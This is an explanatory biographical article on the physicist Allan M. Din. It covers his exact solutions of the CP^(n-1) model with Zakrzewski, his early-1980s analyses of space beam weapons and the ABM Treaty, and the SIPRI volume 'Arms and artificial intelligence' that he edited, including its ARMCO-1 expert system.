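# Allan M. Din: from theoretical physics to SIPRI's 1987 book on arms and artificial intelligence

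## Who is Allan M. Din, and what did he do as a physicist?

Allan M. Din (born 1945) is a Danish theoretical physicist who moved into arms control research in the 1980s. In 1980 and 1981, he and W. J. Zakrzewski of the University of Durham worked out a family of exact solutions that mathematical physicists still use. He later edited *Arms and artificial intelligence* (1987) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

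SIPRI, founded in 1966, is an independent institute that studies armaments, arms control and disarmament. Din wrote about weapons both before and after the start of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the US programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles. The programme followed President Reagan's speech of 23 March 1983.

### Training and posts

The fullest account of Din's career is a three-sentence contributor's note in a volume of conference papers edited by Schaerf, Reid and Carlton (1989). According to the note, which gives no dates, Din is Danish, studied physics at Gothenburg in Sweden, held research posts at CERN (the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva) and the University of Lausanne, and was by then a senior research fellow at SIPRI.

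Din took his doctorate in theoretical physics at Gothenburg in 1974 with the thesis *Theory and application of some local quantum field models* (1974). He was probably working at CERN in March 1979, when its theory series included a preprint by Din, Di Vecchia and Zakrzewski (1979), *Quantum fluctuations in the one-instanton sector of the CP^{n-1} model*. By 1983 he was in Lausanne; *Stopping the Arms Race in Outer Space* (1983), his article in the *Journal of Peace Research*, gives his address as the university's Institute of Theoretical Physics. The dates he arrived at and left CERN and Lausanne are unknown.

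That address also shows that the A. M. Din of the field theory papers is the Allan M. Din who wrote about weapons. Library catalogues also list both the Gothenburg thesis and the SIPRI book under "Din, Allan M., 1945-". Cataloguers copy headings from one another, so this would be weak evidence alone, but together with the address and the contributor's note it makes it very unlikely that they were two people.

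Din was writing about weapons while he and Zakrzewski were still publishing on field theory. Routledge lists his paper "The Prospects for Beam Weapons" in the book from a symposium that SIPRI organised in autumn 1981.

### The CP^(n-1) model

The physics starts from a difficulty with the theories of the nuclear forces, which Rashid (1992) explains in *Quasi-integrable models in (2+1) dimensions*, a Durham thesis that Zakrzewski supervised. The quantities physicists want from these theories are integrals over every possible configuration of a field, and in most cases nobody can compute them. One way around this is to find the solutions of a theory's equations and add up small quantum fluctuations around each. These solutions are the configurations at which the action, a single number the theory assigns to each whole configuration, is stationary. But the method requires all the solutions, and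 in four dimensions the equations are badly nonlinear. Theorists therefore turned to two-dimensional models with some of the same features, such as forces that weaken at short distances and solutions that fall into topological classes.

The CP^(n-1) model is one of these. At each point of a plane the field z is a list of n complex numbers whose squared sizes add up to 1. Two lists that differ only by an overall phase count as the same, so what the field really picks out at each point is a line through the origin in n-dimensional complex space. The set of such lines is the complex projective space CP^(n-1). To keep the phase from mattering, the model uses a derivative with the phase part taken out:

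Dμz = ∂μz − (z†∂μz) z

Here μ is 1 or 2, for the two directions in the plane, and † means the complex conjugate written as a row, so that z†z = 1. The action adds up how fast the field varies:

S = ∫ (|D₁z|² + |D₂z|²) d²x

For S to be finite, the field must approach the same value far away in every direction. The plane then behaves like a sphere, with a single point representing infinity. Each map from that sphere into CP^(n-1) has an integer topological charge, Q, which roughly counts how many times the field wraps around. Continuous changes to the field cannot alter Q.

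Now combine the two coordinates into one complex number, x = x₁ + ix₂, with conjugate x̄, and write D₊ and D₋ for the derivatives with respect to x and x̄. Then:

S = 2 ∫ (|D₊z|² + |D₋z|²) d²x

Q = (1/π) ∫ (|D₊z|² − |D₋z|²) d²x

S is therefore at least 2π|Q|, and equals 2π|Q| only if D₋z or D₊z is zero everywhere. Fields with D₋z = 0 are the instantons, which have the least action possible for their charge, and fields with D₊z = 0 are their mirror images, the anti-instantons.

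Instantons have a simple formula, z = f/|f|, where f is a list of n polynomials in x, with no x̄ and no root common to all of them, and |f| is the length of f. Mathematicians call such an f holomorphic. The instanton's charge is the highest power of x in f. Rashid credits the general form to D'Adda and colleagues, whose work predates Din and Zakrzewski's.

In a 1979 paper, Din, Di Vecchia and Zakrzewski took the next step in the programme by computing the leading quantum fluctuations around a single instanton. Their result disagreed with the 1/n expansion, the rival approximation, which treats n as large. But no one had shown that instantons and anti-instantons were the only finite-action solutions.

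### The solutions of 1980 and 1981

For n = 2 they are the only ones. Rashid reproduces Din and Zakrzewski's argument. Conservation of energy and momentum makes the product (D₋z)†D₊z a function of x alone, and finite action forces it to zero at infinity, so it must be zero everywhere. D₋z and D₊z are therefore perpendicular to each other, and both are also perpendicular to z. Two-dimensional complex space has only one direction perpendicular to z, so one of the two derivatives must be zero.

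With n = 3 or more there is room for both, and Din and Zakrzewski found the solutions that use it. Their construction starts from a holomorphic f and applies the operator

P₊f = ∂f − f (f†∂f)/|f|²

where ∂ is the derivative with respect to x. In words: differentiate f, then subtract whatever part of the result lies along f. Students of linear algebra will recognise the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which turns a set of vectors into perpendicular ones. Applying P₊ again and again gives a sequence f, P₊f, P₊²f and so on, in which every vector is perpendicular to all the others. Since n-dimensional space holds only n perpendicular directions, the sequence has to stop, and P₊ⁿf is always zero. Each non-zero vector in it, divided by its length, solves the equations of the model. The first is an instanton and the last an anti-instanton. Those in between are neither.

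The harder half of the theorem is the converse, that every finite-action solution on the sphere belongs to some such sequence. The proof starts from an arbitrary solution and uses a matching operator P₋, built with the derivative in x̄, to step down the sequence. Each step produces a new perpendicular direction, so the descent must end after finitely many steps, and it can only end at a holomorphic vector. Post and Grundland (2010), in *Analysis of CP^{N−1} sigma models via projective structure*, proved the theorem again using projection matrices instead of vectors, which removes the arbitrary phase from the calculation.

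Post and Grundland credit the discovery to Din and Zakrzewski along with H. J. Borchers and W. D. Garber, followed by R. Sasaki. How Din and Zakrzewski divided their work is unknown, though Zakrzewski (1982), in *Classical solutions of ℂP^{n−1} models and their generalizations*, thanked Din for collaborating on every topic in the talk.

### A worked case

The smallest case with an in-between solution is n = 3. Grundland and Yurduşen (2008), in *Surfaces obtained from CP^{N−1} sigma models*, use the holomorphic vector

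f = (1, √2x, x²)

The calculation takes a few lines. The squared length is |f|² = 1 + 2|x|² + |x|⁴ = (1 + |x|²)². The derivative is ∂f = (0, √2, 2x), and f†∂f = 2x̄(1 + |x|²). Subtracting the part along f leaves

P₊f = (−2x̄, √2(1 − |x|²), 2x) / (1 + |x|²)

This contains both x and x̄, so it is neither holomorphic nor antiholomorphic. A second step gives a multiple of (x̄², −√2x̄, 1), which contains only x̄, and a third gives zero.

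The charges and actions follow from the two integrals above. For the instanton, |D₊z|² = 2/(1 + |x|²)² and D₋z = 0. For the middle solution |D₊z|² and |D₋z|² both equal 2/(1 + |x|²)², so they cancel in the charge and add in the action. The integral of 2/(1 + |x|²)² over the plane is 2π, which gives:

| Solution | Direction | Charge Q | Action S |
|---|---|---|---|
| f (instanton) | (1, √2x, x²) | 2 | 4π |
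| P₊f (in between) | (−2x̄, √2(1 − \|x\|²), 2x) | 0 | 8π |
| P₊²f (anti-instanton) | (x̄², −√2x̄, 1) | −2 | 4π |

The middle solution's charge and action are the sums of those of the instanton and the anti-instanton. Din and Zakrzewski described such solutions as systems of instantons and anti-instantons whose energies add (*Embeddings of classical solutions...*, 1980).

After a fixed change of axes in the three-dimensional complex space, the middle solution becomes the real vector (2x₁, 2x₂, 1 − |x|²)/(1 + |x|²), which is the standard formula for wrapping a plane onto a sphere. This also explains why the charge is zero, since a real field has equal D₊ and D₋ parts.

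### Why the in-between solutions are unstable

An instanton is stable because it has the lowest possible action for its charge, and no small change can alter the charge. The middle solution has charge 0, for which the lowest possible action is 0, but its action is 8π. This alone does not make it unstable, since it could still be a local minimum. Din and Zakrzewski showed that no in-between solution is a local minimum by finding a change that lowers the action of any such solution.

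The change is to add a small amount of D₊z to the field, φ = εD₊z, and to shrink z slightly so that the total length stays 1. Because Q cannot move, any change in S comes entirely from the D₋ part. The equations of the model make D₋φ point exactly along z, and the phase-free derivative discards anything in that direction, so the added piece costs nothing at this order. What remains is the saving from having shrunk z:

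S(new) − S(old) = −4|ε|² ∫ |D₊z|² |D₋z|² d²x

to second order in ε. The integral is positive whenever both derivatives are non-zero, which is what it means to be in between. In the worked case the action drops by (16π/3)|ε|². Rashid, who gives the general derivation, calls these solutions saddle points of the action: it falls in some directions and rises in others.

This was a problem for the original programme. The method of small fluctuations treats the action as rising in every direction away from a solution, like the sides of a bowl, so that configurations further away count for less. Along a direction in which the action falls, they count for more, and the integral no longer converges as it stands. Din and Zakrzewski worked through one such solution in *Quantum fluctuations around a non-instanton solution* (1982) to illustrate problems with the approximation. They returned to classical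 solutions in *Some properties of classical solutions in Grassmannian sigma models* (1983), in models where the field picks out a higher-dimensional subspace instead of a line. The Swiss National Science Foundation supported both papers, which fits the Lausanne address of 1983.

Physicists kept using the construction after the programme it was meant to serve had ended. In *Properties of some (3+1) dimensional vortex solutions of the CP^N model*, Ferreira, Klimas and Zakrzewski (2011) extended it to three dimensions of space and one of time. They let the coefficients in f depend on the sum of the third space coordinate and time, in units where light has speed 1, and then applied the same operator. The results still solve the equations and describe vortices and anti-vortices, which are long parallel tubes of energy, some with waves running along them at the speed of light. Zakrzewski has a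 personal tie to the method, but Post and Grundland, who have none, based their study of surfaces on the same sequence of solutions.

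## What did Din write about weapons in space before he joined SIPRI?

Between 1981 and 1983 Din wrote at least three pieces on weapons in space. One was a conference paper on beam weapons, which damage targets with lasers or beams of fast particles. The other two were articles on halting the arms race in orbit.

Din presented "The prospects for beam weapons" at a SIPRI symposium in Stockholm on 17–20 November 1981, and it was published in Jasani's *Outer space* (1982). Twenty scientists, lawyers and diplomats from 12 countries took part in the symposium. SIPRI intended the papers for two United Nations conferences in the summer of 1982, one on disarmament and one on the peaceful uses of space. Most of the technical papers were about satellites that take pictures, relay messages or help ships and aircraft navigate. Din's paper and the one after it, by Paul Nahin on missile defence from orbit,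 were about weapons that nobody had built yet.

SIPRI advertised the book with questions including whether beam weapons in space could "render nuclear weapons obsolete". Sixteen months after the symposium, Reagan set almost the same goal for the SDI, which was to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" (quoted in a Reagan Library document, 2025). SIPRI's description of the book does not give Din's answer. The physics relevant to the question is well known, but the figures below come from other authors or from simple calculation, not from Din.

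### How a beam weapon would work

The usual target was a missile in its boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, when the engines are burning and satellites can detect the flame. Time's *High Tech On The High Frontier* described a version in which satellites pick up the exhaust and one of them fires a beam that burns through the nose cone and ruins the guidance electronics.

The attraction of directed energy weapons is their speed. Light covers 1,000 km in about three thousandths of a second, and a missile moving at 6 km per second travels only 20 metres in that time. Whoever fires the weapon must aim slightly ahead, but the missile cannot dodge. The weapon can also move quickly to its next target if the power supply allows. But *Directed energy weapons* (Physics Today, 1983) put practical use at least a decade away.

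A laser works by heating the target's surface, which takes several seconds and a clear line of sight. Clouds and rain get in the way, as UNIDIR's *Directed Energy Weapons* (2022) explains; UNIDIR is the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Above the atmosphere there is no weather, but the beam still spreads, because light passing through any opening does. A perfect mirror of diameter D focuses light of wavelength λ, at a distance L, into a spot with a radius of about

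r = 1.22 λL/D

SIPRI (1982), in its yearbook, described the US Air Force's best-known laser weapon of the time as a 400-kilowatt laser carried on an aircraft, with a wavelength of 10.6 micrometres. If this laser were put in orbit with a perfect 10-metre mirror and fired at a missile 1,000 km away, the spot would be about 1.3 metres in radius, and each square centimetre would receive about 8 watts. At that rate, heating an aluminium skin 2 mm thick by 600°C would take around 40 seconds if the metal absorbed all the light, and longer in practice because bare aluminium reflects most of it. The Soviet Union had about 1,400 land-based intercontinental missiles, so a defence against a full attack would have had to work far faster than this.

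The beam also has to stay on one spot. On 1 June 1981 the Air Force fired its airborne laser at a Sidewinder air-to-air missile and hit it without destroying it. A second test two days later reportedly went better because the beam stayed locked on longer.

In a particle beam, by contrast, protons or hydrogen atoms with energies of a few hundred million electronvolts (MeV) pass through a missile's skin and release their energy inside, where they can wreck the electronics. The hard part is getting the beam to the missile, which Andre Gsponer studies in *Physics of high-intensity high-energy Particle Beam Propagation* (2014). Like Din, Gsponer came to the subject from CERN, and he wrote the first part of his study at SIPRI.

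If the particles are electrically charged, they repel one another and the beam swells. The satellite firing them also builds up the opposite charge, which pulls them back. Gsponer gives a formula for how far a beam travels before its radius doubles. For a beam with a current of 100 milliamperes and a starting radius of 20 cm, that distance is about 2,600 km for 500 MeV electrons but only about 4 km for protons of the same energy. (Gsponer prints 100 metres for protons, apparently because he left out their greater mass.) The thin plasma around the Earth can cancel some of the repulsion, but the Earth's magnetic field also bends the beam. In a field of 0.3 gauss, typical of low orbits, 500 MeV protons crossing the field lines move in a circle with a radius of about 120 km, so they would never reach a target 1,000 km away.

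Neutral atoms avoid both problems. Accelerators cannot push neutral atoms, so designers start with hydrogen atoms that carry an extra electron, accelerate and aim them, and strip off the extra electron at the end. From there the atoms fly in straight lines, and the size of the spot depends on how nearly parallel those lines are. Physicists measure this with the emittance, ε, which is roughly the beam's radius multiplied by its spread in angle. A beam with a starting radius r₀ can make a spot no smaller than

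r = εL/r₀

For a 20 cm beam to produce a spot 1 metre in radius at 1,000 km, ε has to be 2 × 10⁻⁷ metre-radians. According to Gsponer, Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States developed an accelerator and a focusing system that met this requirement. The weapon would also have to be aimed to within about a millionth of a radian, the angle that one metre spans at 1,000 km.

Neutral beams work only above the atmosphere, because collisions with air knock off the atoms' remaining electrons and leave them charged. Charged beams can travel through air, but perhaps for only a few kilometres, so Physics Today suggested them for defending ships.

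The satellite would also need a lot of power. A beam of 500 MeV particles at 100 milliamperes carries 50 megawatts. If the accelerator converted a fifth of its electricity into beam power, the satellite would need 250 megawatts, about as much as a small power station produces. This agrees with the "hundreds of megawatts" in Space Studies Institute's *Military Implications of an SPS*, a 1980 report on the military uses of solar power satellites.

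### The articles of 1983 and the ABM Treaty

Din's *Stopping the Arms Race in Outer Space* appeared on 1 September 1983, five months after Reagan's speech. Din does not mention the speech in the abstract, and journals publish slowly, so he may have drafted the article before Reagan spoke.

Din expected the military build-up in space to reach a climax in the second half of the 1980s. Weapons based in space worried him most, because he thought they would make nuclear war more likely, whether by accident or on purpose. He also thought existing treaties, including the ABM Treaty, offered less and less protection, and that stopping the trend would take a special effort.

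The abstract does not explain how space weapons might lead to accidental war, but other critics of the period did. Both superpowers relied on satellites to warn of an attack and communicate with their forces. If a government's warning satellites stopped working during a crisis, it could have trouble telling a malfunction from the start of a nuclear strike. Two months after Din's article, the Federation of American Scientists' *Space Weapons Race* (1983) warned that a race in anti-satellite weapons would make the nuclear balance much less stable.

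Critics also argued that missile defence could encourage a deliberate attack. A defence too leaky to stop a full first strike might still stop the few missiles an enemy had left after being hit, which would give each side a reason to strike first.

The ABM Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, was meant to prevent this. It banned nationwide defences against long-range missiles, and a 1974 protocol limited each country to one site with at most 100 interceptors. Article V also banned developing, testing or deploying missile defences based in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile launchers on land.

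One gap in the treaty was that it did not limit anti-satellite weapons. A weapon that can hit a missile in space can probably hit a satellite too, so a country could develop much of the technology for missile defence while calling it anti-satellite work. The two governments had also agreed to discuss limits on any future defences that used "other physical principles", such as lasers. In October 1985 the Reagan administration argued from this wording that the treaty allowed tests of such weapons in space, though it said it would keep to the stricter reading for the time being. Din had by then been warning about the treaty for two years, but it is unclear from the abstract which weakness he had in mind.

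Nor does it name any remedies. Din published another article in 1983, "Steps towards a demilitarization of outer space", in the journal *Transnational Perspectives*, and the title suggests that he had specific measures in view. Several were under discussion:

- In August 1981 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty banning weapons of any kind in orbit. SIPRI pointed out that this would not cover the missile that the United States was developing to hit satellites from an F-15 fighter, or Soviet interceptors that struck before completing an orbit.
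- France had proposed an international agency in 1978 that would use satellites to check whether countries kept to arms control agreements. A United Nations study put the cost at about $1.5 billion over ten years once the agency operated its own satellite. SIPRI supported keeping the idea alive, partly because only the two superpowers could then do such checking themselves.
- The Federation of American Scientists wanted an immediate halt to anti-satellite tests. It argued that neither country could yet threaten the other's vital satellites, and that more advanced weapons would make verification harder.

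### The case for missile defence

The Heritage Foundation's *Space Weapons, The Key to Assured Survival* complained that the United States had relied since the mid-1960s on the threat of retaliation to prevent a nuclear attack. The moral objection to this policy is that if deterrence fails, the government can do nothing but kill millions of people in the other country. Reason's *Ending Missile MADness* (1979) presented beam weapons as a way out of this "balance of terror" almost three years before Din gave his paper. Near the start of *Strategic Defense Initiative*, his case for the programme, the SDI's chief scientist Gerold Yonas (1985) quoted Reagan as asking whether it would not be better to save lives than to avenge them.

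Din's fear of accidental war can also be used to argue for missile defence. Retaliation can't stop a missile launched by mistake, but even a modest defence might. Supporters of defence also argued that an imperfect system would discourage a deliberate attack, since the attacker could not know which warheads would get through. They expected this to make the nuclear order more stable and improve the prospects for arms control.

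Much of this depends on cost. If an extra missile or decoy costs less than the defences needed to stop it, the other side can build more, leading to the arms race that Din feared. Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, accepted this in 1985 when he said that any defence would have to be cheaper to expand than the forces attacking it.

The early estimates were discouraging. The SDI office expected a first, interim system to cost about $60 billion. But according to a press report in the Reagan Library (2025), Christopher Cunningham of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calculated that stopping the Soviet missiles of the 1990s would take 30,000 to 40,000 interceptors, projectiles that destroy a missile by hitting it. Many missiles would still get through if the Soviet Union used decoys. Beam weapons were further off. In a passage printed in The Scientist from the American Physical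 Society's 1987 *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, the study group estimated that every candidate needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence.

Not all supporters accepted this. The SDI office's reply, SDIO (1987), included the newspaper article "Physicist Confident of SDI Technology", by a member of the study group. Din had joined the argument in 1985 with an article in *International Defense Review*, "Strategic defense technology – fact or fiction?"

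### How Din's forecasts turned out

Din was partly right about the late 1980s. Annual spending on the SDI rose from about $1.4 billion in 1985 to more than $3.5 billion in 1989. In September 1985 a missile from a US F-15 destroyed a satellite, and in May 1987 the Soviet Union launched a mock-up of a laser battle station, which failed to reach orbit. Research and testing peaked in these years, but neither country deployed the space-based weapons that most worried Din. The Soviet Union had announced a halt to its anti-satellite tests in August 1983, shortly before his article appeared. The US Congress blocked further tests against satellites after 1985, and the F-15 programme ended in 1988. Lakoff and York (1989), in *A Shield in Space?*, judged the SDI a case of misplaced faith in technology, and in 1993 the Clinton administration closed it down in favour of defences against shorter-range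 missiles.

His warning about the treaty proved more accurate, although it took longer to come true. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002. openDemocracy reported that the Bush administration was also spending more on missile defence, including an airborne laser and a more powerful laser for use in space. The space laser never flew. The airborne laser, a chemical laser in a Boeing 747, destroyed a ballistic missile during its boost phase in February 2010, but its range was too short for practical use and the Pentagon cancelled it soon afterwards.

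Particle beams have made less progress. In July 1989 Los Alamos sent a small accelerator into space on a rocket and fired a neutral beam from it, in an experiment called BEAR. The particles had an energy of about 1 MeV, compared with the 500 MeV in Gsponer's examples. In 2022 UNIDIR still considered particle beam weapons far from operational use, while high-power lasers were getting close. Israel's military received its first Iron Beam, a ground-based laser for shooting down rockets and drones, in December 2025. Rockets and drones are much easier targets than an intercontinental missile 1,000 km away.

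Anti-satellite testing resumed long after the decade Din had in mind. China destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007, leaving debris that still circles the Earth. India did the same in 2019, and Russia in 2021. In May 2024 Russia launched a satellite that some observers believe is a weapon for attacking other satellites, according to AlphaGalileo's *Space militarisation could pose a challenge to global security*. The month before, Russia had vetoed a United Nations resolution against nuclear weapons in space.

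Plans for missile defence from orbit have also returned. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new national missile defence, since renamed Golden Dome, that is to include interceptors in space. *Weaponisation of Outer Space* (Kadam, 2026) describes serious efforts under way to deploy weapons in space.

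## How did Din come to edit SIPRI's book on AI and arms, and what did he say in it?

Din came to artificial intelligence through missile defence. He was at SIPRI by early 1986, wrote about the risks of military computing that year, and then edited *Arms and artificial intelligence*. In the book he argued that failures of control in military AI could lead to accidental war, which he had already feared from space weapons in 1983, but that the same technology could also help arms control. He tried to use it for arms control himself with a program called ARMCO-1.

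### Din's time at SIPRI

The earliest firm evidence of Din at SIPRI is a footnote in *Nuclear weapons* (Arkin, Burrows and colleagues, 1986), a chapter in that year's SIPRI yearbook. It names him as one of the chapter's seven authors and places him at the institute. The chapter covers events up to January 1986. The other six wrote the matching chapter without him in SIPRI's *World Armaments and Disarmament* (1985) and again in the 1987 yearbook (SIPRI, 1987), which has no chapter by Din. He probably arrived during 1985, though a researcher can spend a year at an institute without writing for its yearbook.

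It is unclear when Din left SIPRI. Schaerf and colleagues call him a senior research fellow there in a note published in 1989, but the papers in their volume come from a 1987 conference, and the note may be just as old. The staff lists in SIPRI's thirtieth-anniversary history should give the dates.

Din also kept up an interest in nuclear testing. In 1987 he published *Nuclear test bans*, a six-page article with three graphs, in the *Journal of Peace Research*. The subject was topical because the Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and was pressing for a complete ban, while the United States and Britain refused to reopen negotiations. Much of the technical argument was about whether seismometers could distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The catalogue entry does not show which side Din took.

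### From missile defence to computers

In 1986 Din contributed "Strategic Computing: New Risks and Vulnerabilities" to SIPRI's *Arms and Disarmament*, a collection of short articles for the institute's twentieth anniversary. The editors put it in the part on outer space, right after chapters on the SDI and the arms race in orbit, although the book also had a chapter on the command and control of nuclear weapons. This suggests that Din's interest in computers grew out of his work on missile defence.

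The connection was battle management, the computing that would run a defence during an attack. Satellites would have to detect hundreds of launches, track each missile, assign a weapon to it, check whether the shot had worked, and later distinguish warheads from decoys. Missiles would be in their boost phase for only a few minutes, too little time for people to approve each shot. A panel advising the Pentagon estimated that the software would need 6 to 10 million lines of code.

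In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from another advisory panel, on computing for the SDI, because he thought nobody could ever trust such software. Large programs become reliable through use, as people find and fix the errors, but the SDI's would have to work the first time. Its programmers would also have to guess what decoys and tactics the enemy would choose. The rest of the panel disagreed and proposed dividing the defence into loosely connected groups of satellites that could fight on their own, so that an error in one would not bring down the others. Parnas replied that the groups would still need each other's data to track their targets.

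AI also had its own military programme. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Programme to develop machine intelligence. DARPA chose three initial applications: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help manage battles around an aircraft carrier.

These developments match SIPRI's stated reason for the book. Computing was less visible than other weapon developments, but its importance in military decisions had grown steadily since the start of the decade, and it might become essential to projects such as the SDI. SIPRI called the book the first attempt at a broad overview of machine intelligence and international security. It is unclear whether Din or SIPRI proposed the book.

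### The other contributors

Din's overview makes up the first of the book's four parts. In the second, which explains the technology, Robert Dale introduces artificial intelligence, Lennart Fahlén covers the hardware it needs, and Alex Andrew compares human and machine intelligence in conflict.

The third part is about weapons and strategy. Ingvar Åkersten writes on the Strategic Computing Programme, Randolph Nikutta on the automated battlefield, and Herbert Lin on software for missile defence. Three Soviet authors, Gennady Kochetkov, Vladimir Averchev and Viktor Sergeev, discuss AI and disarmament.

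The book's last part covers arms control. Torleiv Orhaug writes about computers in monitoring and verification, Paul Davis about simulating nuclear strategy, and Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour about the game theory of verification. Din's chapter on ARMCO-1 comes last.

A simple game shows how the subjects of this part fit together. Suppose a country gains g by cheating on a treaty undetected and loses c if it is caught. Inspectors check with probability q, and when they check they find a violation with probability d. Cheating then does not pay if

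qd > g/(g + c)

If the loss from being caught is four times the gain from cheating, the right-hand side is 1/5. Perfect inspectors then need to check one time in five, while inspectors who miss half of all violations need to check two times in five. Better monitoring technology, such as computers that find missile sites in satellite pictures, raises d, which makes a treaty easier to enforce. Real disputes are messier than this textbook game, partly because an inspector can also raise a false alarm.

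At least two of the contributors had worked with SIPRI before. Orhaug co-wrote a paper on extracting information from images for the 1981 symposium on space, and it comes just before Din's paper on beam weapons in the published volume. Sergeev co-wrote a paper on battle management for SIPRI's 1985 conference on space weapons, which appears under the spelling "Sergeyev" in the book edited by Jasani. Din may well have found both through these meetings, but there is no direct evidence of how he chose any of the contributors.

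Davis, by contrast, worked at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US military. *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* (Bennett and Davis, 1984) described a war game in which a computer could play any or all of the sides. The game combined ordinary combat simulation with expert systems, programs that apply written rules taken from specialists. The Office of the Secretary of Defense had asked for it.

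The book carries the date 1987, but booksellers give 4 February 1988 as the day Din's volume went on sale.

### Accidental war and failures of control

Din's opening chapter surveys AI and its prospects in weapons and arms control. Recent events supported his warning about control failures. On 9 November 1979 a training exercise loaded into the US warning computers appeared on officers' screens as a large Soviet attack. In June 1980 a faulty chip made the displays show changing numbers of incoming missiles, and some bomber crews started their engines. Both times officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert.

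People caught these errors because they had time to look at other evidence. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. Arkin, Din and their colleagues recorded in the yearbook that the United States had deployed 108 Pershing II missiles in West Germany by the end of 1985. These could reach targets in the western Soviet Union in roughly ten minutes. Having less time strengthens a government's case for letting a computer interpret the warning, but it also reduces the chance that someone will notice if the computer is wrong.

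A program can also make mistakes less likely. If it compares reports from satellites and radars, it may detect within seconds that only one of them shows an attack. The risk of a mistake therefore depends largely on whether the program adds a check or replaces one. In missile defence it would have to replace the human check, at least in the boost phase, since nobody could review each shot. Firing at a missile that does not exist would be far less serious than launching a nuclear strike by mistake, but an opponent might interpret a sudden burst of activity from armed satellites as the start of an attack.

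Din returned to these matters in a paper called "Arms, Decision-Making and Information Technology" at the 1987 conference in Castiglioncello, Italy. Schaerf and colleagues placed it in the part on command and control, between Paul Bracken's paper on routine nuclear operations and Desmond Ball's on controlling a nuclear war in a single region. They had a separate part for the SDI, so Din probably wrote about how computers affect the decisions of leaders and commanders in general, with missile defence as one case.

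### ARMCO-1 and how expert systems work

SIPRI lists ARMCO-1 as an expert system for nuclear arms control. Programs of this type had a standard design, but SIPRI's description of the book doesn't include ARMCO-1's inputs, rules or answers, so it is unclear whether the program compared arsenals, judged proposals or checked compliance.

An expert system keeps its knowledge separate from its reasoning. The knowledge is a list of if-then rules, which a programmer writes after questioning specialists. An inference engine, which is a general program, finds rules whose conditions match the known facts, adds their conclusions to the facts, and repeats until it reaches an answer. A program from the mid-1990s for judging which countries could build nuclear weapons worked this way, and its rules drew on a database of countries.

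SALT II, the 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear forces, provides a convenient example. The United States never ratified it but promised to respect its limits. The following rules are an illustration based on the treaty and are not taken from ARMCO-1:

- If a launcher holds a long-range missile with several separately aimed warheads, count it.
- If a heavy bomber is equipped with long-range cruise missiles, count it.
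- If the total is more than 1,320, report a violation.

According to the yearbook chapter that Din helped write, at the start of 1986 the United States had 550 Minuteman III, 288 Poseidon and 360 Trident missiles with multiple warheads, or 1,198 in all. Adding 120 cruise missile bombers would bring the total to 1,318, which is legal. The 123rd bomber would bring it to 1,321, and the program would report a violation. It could also list the rules it had used to reach that result. This was one of the main attractions of expert systems, because a diplomat who disliked the answer could see which step to dispute.

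President Reagan announced in May 1986 that the treaty would no longer bind US decisions, and the United States exceeded the ceiling that November. By then it had added a submarine with 24 launchers and retired two with 32 between them, which reduced the missile count to 1,190, so the 131st bomber put the total over the limit.

A spreadsheet could do this sum. Expert systems were more useful where the evidence was uncertain. MYCIN, a medical program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, gave each conclusion a certainty between −1 (definitely false) and 1 (definitely true). If two rules both supported a conclusion, with positive certainties a and b, it combined them as

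a + b(1 − a)

Two clues worth 0.6 and 0.5 therefore gave a certainty of 0.8. An arms control program could combine clues about a hidden missile in the same way, but the formula assumes that the clues are independent. If two intelligence reports were based on the same photograph, the program would count that evidence twice, and the certainty it calculated would be too high.

The hardest disputes were about the facts and wording that such a program takes as given. SALT II allowed each side one new type of intercontinental missile. The Soviet Union used its allowance for the SS-24 and called another missile, the SS-25, a modernised version of the old SS-13. Under the treaty, a modernised missile's size and carrying capacity could not differ from the old one's by more than 5 per cent. But the two governments disagreed about how much the SS-13 could carry, so they reached opposite conclusions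 from the same rule. In the dispute over tests of space-based defences under the ABM Treaty, they could not agree on the rule itself.

Rules also go out of date. The nuclear program from the 1990s came with a notice that its knowledge only went up to 1995. On 8 December 1987, two months before Din's book went on sale, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which abolished their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and introduced inspections inside each other's countries. If ARMCO-1 dealt with those missiles, Din would have had to add new rules almost at once.

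### Reception and later use

At least one academic journal reviewed the book, in the three-page *Book Review* (1989), but the index entry does not indicate the reviewer's opinion.

In 2022 researchers on AI and arms control still called the book seminal. They started their own discussion from Din's metaphor of the double-edged sword and also drew on Orhaug's chapter on monitoring. They pointed out that AI had been a niche technology in Din's day but was about to enter almost every branch of the armed forces, and that systems that learn from data had replaced expert systems.

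That change affects both sides of Din's argument. An engineer can read an expert system's rules and find the one that caused a mistake. A neural network has no such rules, so its failures are harder to predict and explain. But neural networks are much better at recognising objects in pictures, which specialists struggled to write rules for, so they are more useful for the monitoring that Orhaug described.

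SIPRI now has a Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme, led by Vincent Boulanin. At a SIPRI workshop in Stockholm, experts from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states discussed whether military AI makes nuclear escalation more likely.
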